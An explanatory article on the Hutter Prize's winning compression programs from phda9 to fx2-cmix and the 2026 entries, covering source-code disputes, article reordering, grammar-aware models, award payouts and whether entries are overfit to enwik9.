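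Much less information is available about how the last two winning programs work. An early version of decomp8 reached 15,986,677 bytes in April 2009, and Ratushnyak reduced this by 37,000 bytes a month later. The decompressor took up only 16,720 bytes, which is too little for a word list like the one in paq8hp5, so if decomp8 used one, it must have been in the archive.

The next award came more than eight years later, for phda9, which Ratushnyak released as a Linux program without source code. Hutter says it builds on the PAQ8 family. The table lists its memory use as 1,048 MB and its running time as about 5 hours.

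Ratushnyak describes his general approach in *What Hutter Prize winning entries reveal about descriptive complexity*. He treats the file as a series of levels, from bits up through characters, words, sentences and paragraphs to whole articles. At any one level, giving a program more time and memory helps less and less, and the compressed size approaches a floor. Also using the regularities of the next level lowers that floor. A dictionary does this for words. For paragraphs, he suggests switching models on and off according to the type of text, since web addresses need different models from English sentences. For articles, he suggests placing similar ones together, such as those about people or places.

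He thinks a large enough neural network could eventually discover all these rules from the file. But a programmer who builds in the most important ones can compress the file to the same size with much less computing, which matters because the contest limits time and memory. Hutter had hoped instead for programs that learn the rules themselves.

### The missing source code

On 23 August 2006, in the contest's first month, Cilibrasi argued that under its rules a self-interested contestant would publish only the executable, because releasing the source would help rivals. He proposed keeping a separate record, with its own prize money, for open-source programs. Mahoney doubted that anyone could enforce openness, since an entrant could make the source unreadable. He expected open programs to have an advantage anyway because many people could improve them, and he said PAQ's open-source licence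 was key to its success.

Hutter's later account supports Cilibrasi. He writes in the FAQ that past winners didn't release their source code, which made their entries "useless to others" and made Ratushnyak hard to beat. He feared that the winners' ideas might be lost forever.

For the first two awards, though, his account is wrong. Bowery called paq8hp12 open source in his announcement, and Mahoney posted the code of an equivalent version in July 2007. Bill Pettis took model improvements from Ratushnyak's paq8hp5 for a new PAQ version in November 2006, and Byron Knoll used code from the paq8hp series in the first version of cmix in 2014. Mahoney also offered newcomers a simpler starting point, lpaq1, which ran 35 times faster than paq8l and produced files about 10 percent bigger. *A Systematic Evaluation of Coding Strategies for Sparse Binary Images (2020)* describes this design's mixer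 as having seven inputs, compared with paq8l's 552.

The complaint fits phda9 better, and apparently decomp8 too, though Hutter notes that phda9's transforms written specifically for this Wikipedia file are public. Secrecy may have protected Ratushnyak's lead after 2009, but nobody else had won in the two years when the record holder's code was available.

The memory limit was also an obstacle. By November 2016, cmix had compressed enwik8 to 15,616,139 bytes, including its zipped program, which was 2.1 percent less than decomp8's total. But cmix used about 28 GB of memory in Mahoney's tests, far more than the prize allowed. A year later, phda9 produced a smaller file using about 1 GB of memory. A later version of phda9, still without source code, became the baseline when the contest moved to enwik9.

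## Who has won on the 1 GB file, and how were the gains made?

In the 1 GB contest, the program to beat was version 1.8 of phda9, which Ratushnyak had released in July 2019. It gave a total size of 116,673,681 bytes and took about 23 hours. Nobody beat it in 2020. Its source code was secret, so entrants couldn't build on it directly. The strongest open-source alternative, Byron Knoll's cmix, needed far more time and memory than the rules allowed.

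On 1 January 2021 Hutter began easing the target by 5,000 bytes a day. He explains in the Hutter Prize's FAQ that this came to about 1.5 percent a year, enough to produce a winner before the end of the year. He eased it gradually so that nobody could win just by being the first to notice the change.

A winner turned up after five months, and three more followed by late 2024. The Hutter Prize's official table gives these sizes, dates and awards:

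| Program | Winner | Date | Total size (bytes) | Gain | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phda9 1.8 (baseline) | – | 4 July 2019 | 116,673,681 | – | – |
| starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 31 May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 1.13% | €9,000 |
| fast-cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 16 July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | €5,187 |
| fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 2 February 2024 | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | €6,911 |
| fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 3 September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | €7,950 |

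Mahoney's benchmark, which doesn't count the compressor, lists each winner at about 0.4 MB less.

### Starlit and the order of the articles

Margaritov's main idea was to change the order in which the program reads the articles. A context-mixing compressor builds statistics from the text as it goes, but it has only 10 GB of memory for them, and new statistics gradually replace old ones. If two articles about volcanoes are far apart in the file, the program may have lost much of what it learned from the first by the time it reaches the second.

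Bowery (2021), in *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments*, invited the public to examine the entry, and Margaritov answered questions about the method there. Margaritov used Doc2Vec, a program that turns each article into a list of 300 numbers, with similar articles getting similar lists. He treated each list as a point in a space of 300 dimensions and looked for a short route that visits every point once. This is the travelling salesman problem, and he used an existing solver called Concorde for it. Starlit compresses the articles in the order of that route.

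A reader named Jeroen van der Burg pointed out that in a route, only one article can come directly after any given article, even if several would benefit from following it. He suggested saving a copy of the program's memory, compressing a few related articles, and then restoring the copy. Margaritov thought this might help with a group of articles that resemble each other but nothing else in the file, since what the program learns from them is little use afterwards. About ten copies would fit within the disk limit, but writing and reading them takes time that the program could use for prediction, and the instructions for doing so would take up extra bytes.

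The rest of starlit came from earlier programs. It prepares the text with the dictionary from phda9 and compresses the result with a reduced version of cmix. Cmix uses a wider range of models than PAQ does, including Ratushnyak's old paq8hp model. Another component uses prediction by partial matching (PPM), which bases its predictions on what followed the longest matching stretch of earlier text. A third is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it.

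Knoll ran Starlit's published code and got a larger total than Margaritov had reported. Margaritov found that he had left out the decompressor's code and dictionary, about 192 KB together. The official total matches the sizes Mahoney measured on his laptop, 401,505 bytes for the compressor and 114,951,433 for the archive. That total is 154,006 bytes below the original 1 percent threshold, so Margaritov would have won even if Hutter had not eased the target.

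Hutter still paid him a bonus for the easing. The FAQ lists the award as 8,260 euros, which is the minimum of 5,000 euros plus 21.73 euros for each of the 150 days since 1 January. The official table lists 9,000 euros. This may be rounded up from 8,920 euros, which is the same bonus added to the 5,660 euros that Starlit's actual gain of 1.13 percent was worth. The table's figure is more likely to be the amount paid, because the site's running total of payouts also uses it.

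### Two years to make the next gain fast enough

Margaritov had to publish his code, and Knoll took only ten days to submit an improved version. His cmix-hp gave the PPM model much more memory by keeping most of it in a file on disk, since the rules allow far more disk space than RAM. Mahoney measured the compressor and archive at a combined 114,110,299 bytes, 1.08 percent below starlit. In the notes to cmix-hp, Knoll thanks Margaritov for releasing starlit, Eugene Shelwien for the PPM code and Orav for suggesting improvements. Hutter had made open source a condition of the prize to encourage this kind of borrowing.

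But cmix-hp was too slow. Knoll told Hutter in July 2021 that he could make it 5 percent faster, but not 10 percent, and still beat starlit by 1 percent. The version he released in August was 1.01 percent smaller than starlit but exceeded even the relaxed time limit, and it never won an award.

The next award went to Kumar's fast-cmix in July 2023. Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* describes him as a New York developer for a high-frequency trading fund. His contribution was largely speed. At 114,156,155 bytes, fast-cmix was 46 KB larger than the first cmix-hp, but it finished in about 43 hours, according to the official table. Mahoney's benchmark lists 34 hours for fast-cmix and 53 for cmix-hp, though not necessarily on the same computer.

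The second record on enwik9 matched a level of compression that Knoll had reached two years earlier, but within the time limit. Speed affects compression in this contest because each model added to the mixture takes time for every bit of the file. The starlit family was already at the time limit, so a faster program would have room for more models.

### Wikipedia's layout and English grammar

Orav used some of that room. His fx-cmix replaced the paq8hp model, from Ratushnyak's entries of 2006 and 2007, with a new one called fxcm. According to the description of *fx-cmix*, the new model detects the kind of text it is processing and adjusts its contexts to suit. It recognises brackets, quotations, lists, tables, links and templates (reusable blocks that Wikipedia editors insert into articles). In a table, for example, the entry in the row above may predict the next character better than the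 words just before it. Orav also divided most of the contexts among 30 main predictors to make better use of memory.

His next entry, *fx2-cmix*, gave the model some grammatical information. Earlier versions worked only with the short codes that the dictionary substitutes for words. These codes hide the spelling, so a model can't use the fact that "compressed" and "compressing" are forms of the same verb. *fx2-cmix* turns the codes back into words as it goes and keeps the plain text in a separate buffer. A stemmer then strips the endings, so that both forms count as the same word when the model looks up what followed it earlier. *fx2-cmix* also labels words by type, including articles, conjunctions, prepositions and linking adverbs such as "however".

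The program uses these labels to keep four parallel records of the recent text:

- The first contains the words in their coded form.
- The second contains every stemmed word in the current sentence and starts again at the next one.
- The third covers the current paragraph and leaves out articles, conjunctions, linking adverbs and words marked as male or female.
- The fourth also leaves out prepositions and adverbs of manner.

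For the phrase "the history of the city and the port", the fourth record keeps only "history", "city" and "port". A model that predicts "port" from the two words before it in this record uses "history" and "city" instead of "and the", which could precede almost any noun. Orav and Knoll also lengthened each record from 64 words to 256. They write that knowing the new word types "allowed large amounts of compression improvements".

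To make up for the extra time all this took, they removed seven predictors, six models that look for repeated passages, and three mixers from the cmix part of the program. They also made the mixers skip weight updates whenever the prediction error was small. To stay under the memory limit, fx2-cmix keeps its PPM data on disk, as cmix-hp did. They warn that this writes so much data that it can shorten the life of a solid-state drive.

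Orav and Knoll also computed a new article order. They used an embedding model, a neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to convert each article into 1,024 numbers. They then reduced each list to a single number with a method called t-SNE, which tends to keep similar articles close together, and sorted the articles by that number. Next, they divided the sequence into clusters and restored the articles' original relative order within each cluster. This probably reduces the space needed to store the list, because the article numbers then rise steadily within a cluster. Finally, they reversed the whole order and moved some kinds of page to the end by hand, such as image pages and disambiguation pages, which list articles with similar titles.

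The embedding model was voyage-large-2-instruct, a commercial model trained on a great deal of outside text. Its parameters don't count towards the entry's size because neither the compressor nor the decompressor runs it. The entry includes only the order derived from the model. The compressed list is about the same size as the one in cmix-hp, so any benefit from the new order came with almost no increase in size.

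### Payouts and pace up to 2024

The prize site lists a total payout so far of 29,945 euros, which covers the first seven awards but not the 7,950 euros for fx2-cmix. With that eighth award, the total is 37,895 euros, of which 29,048 went to winners on enwik9.

From phda9 to fx2-cmix, the total size fell by 5,880,553 bytes, or 5.0 percent, in a little over five years. Hutter writes in the FAQ that he realistically expects "at most a 1% improvement per year for the next 20 years or so", and the average rate over this period was close to that. But progress was uneven, with more than half of the reduction coming from Orav's two entries, seven months apart.

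### The entries of 2026

In late June 2026, more than a year and a half after its award, fx2-cmix was still the record in the official table. By late October the record was 100,424,672 bytes, 9.4 percent smaller. This four-month gain was nearly twice the gain from 2019 to 2024. Under the award formula, it is worth roughly 47,000 to 49,000 euros, depending on how many steps it took, which is more than all eight earlier awards combined. Since July 2019, the record has shrunk by an average of about 2 percent a year, twice what Hutter expected.

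One of the entries from this period, *cmix-obias*, became public in August. It builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix. Its description lists neither a total size nor an award, but it covers the changes in some detail.

Like fast-cmix, the entry first sped up the program, using fifteen optimisations that made it 76 percent faster. It uses the time saved to run a larger LSTM with 256 cells, which hold the network's running summary. The "obias" in the name refers to a change in how this network predicts the next character. The program adds the PPM model's prediction to the network's output with a fixed weight of 0.15, so the network starts from a reasonable guess.

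The entry also contains a second, very small network that corrects the final predictions. Unlike the main LSTM, it is already trained, and its weights take up 23,002 bytes. Because these bytes count twice, the network has to shrink the compressed text by more than 46,000 bytes to be worth including. That is only about 0.04 percent of the total, so a slight improvement in prediction is enough.

AI coding agents may have contributed to the flood of entries that Bowery reported in August. He doesn't give a cause, and the description of cmix-obias doesn't mention help from AI. Compression suits such agents because a program can check each result and the score is a single number. In a project called ml-intern-explorers, language-model agents work together on enwik8. They post plans on a shared message board, claim research directions such as PAQ variants or new preprocessing, run the experiments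 and publish the results. The project's score counts the compressed file and a zipped decompressor, so its rules differ from the prize's.

### Are the programs tuned to one file?

Fraser says nobody knows what the winning programs have learned. In January 2026, before these entries, he argued that it must be possible to build a system "heavily overfit to enwik9", meaning that it exploits peculiarities of this file that wouldn't help with any other. He thinks PAQ8 doesn't have this problem but more recent entries probably do. He notes that winners often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and that some removed good image-compression code because it was no use on this file.

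The Hutter Prize's detailed rules permit such tuning. Hutter replies that the major progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data instead of having them written in, and that this learning will carry over to other texts. He adds that enwik9 covers so much human knowledge that tuning a program to it amounts to tuning it for human environments.

Some parts of the winning programs clearly fit Hutter's description. The mixers and the LSTM start with no information about the file and would learn from any other text in the same way.

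But the changes that set one winner apart from the last were often of the other kind. An article order for enwik9 is useless for any other file, although the method for producing it would work on another encyclopedia. The word types in fx2-cmix would help with other English text, but Orav and Knoll wrote them into the program, which Hutter said would not bring the major progress. Yet fx2-cmix made the largest gain of the four winners up to 2024. Starlit even had a tuned random seed, which sets the LSTM's starting weights and contains no knowledge of language. Margaritov had chosen it for one AMD processor, and he estimated that running the program on a different processor added about 30 KB to the compressed size.

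Mahoney's tests on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, also give Fraser some support. On the full file, cmix-hp beat starlit, and starlit beat phda9. On enwik8 the order was reversed, with phda9 at 15.01 MB, starlit at 15.22 MB and cmix-hp at 15.96 MB. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mahoney ran starlit and cmix-hp on enwik8 in a general mode rather than the one designed for enwik9, and because large models need a lot of text before they predict well. Still, a 1 percent lead on enwik9 evidently didn't guarantee a lead on enwik8.
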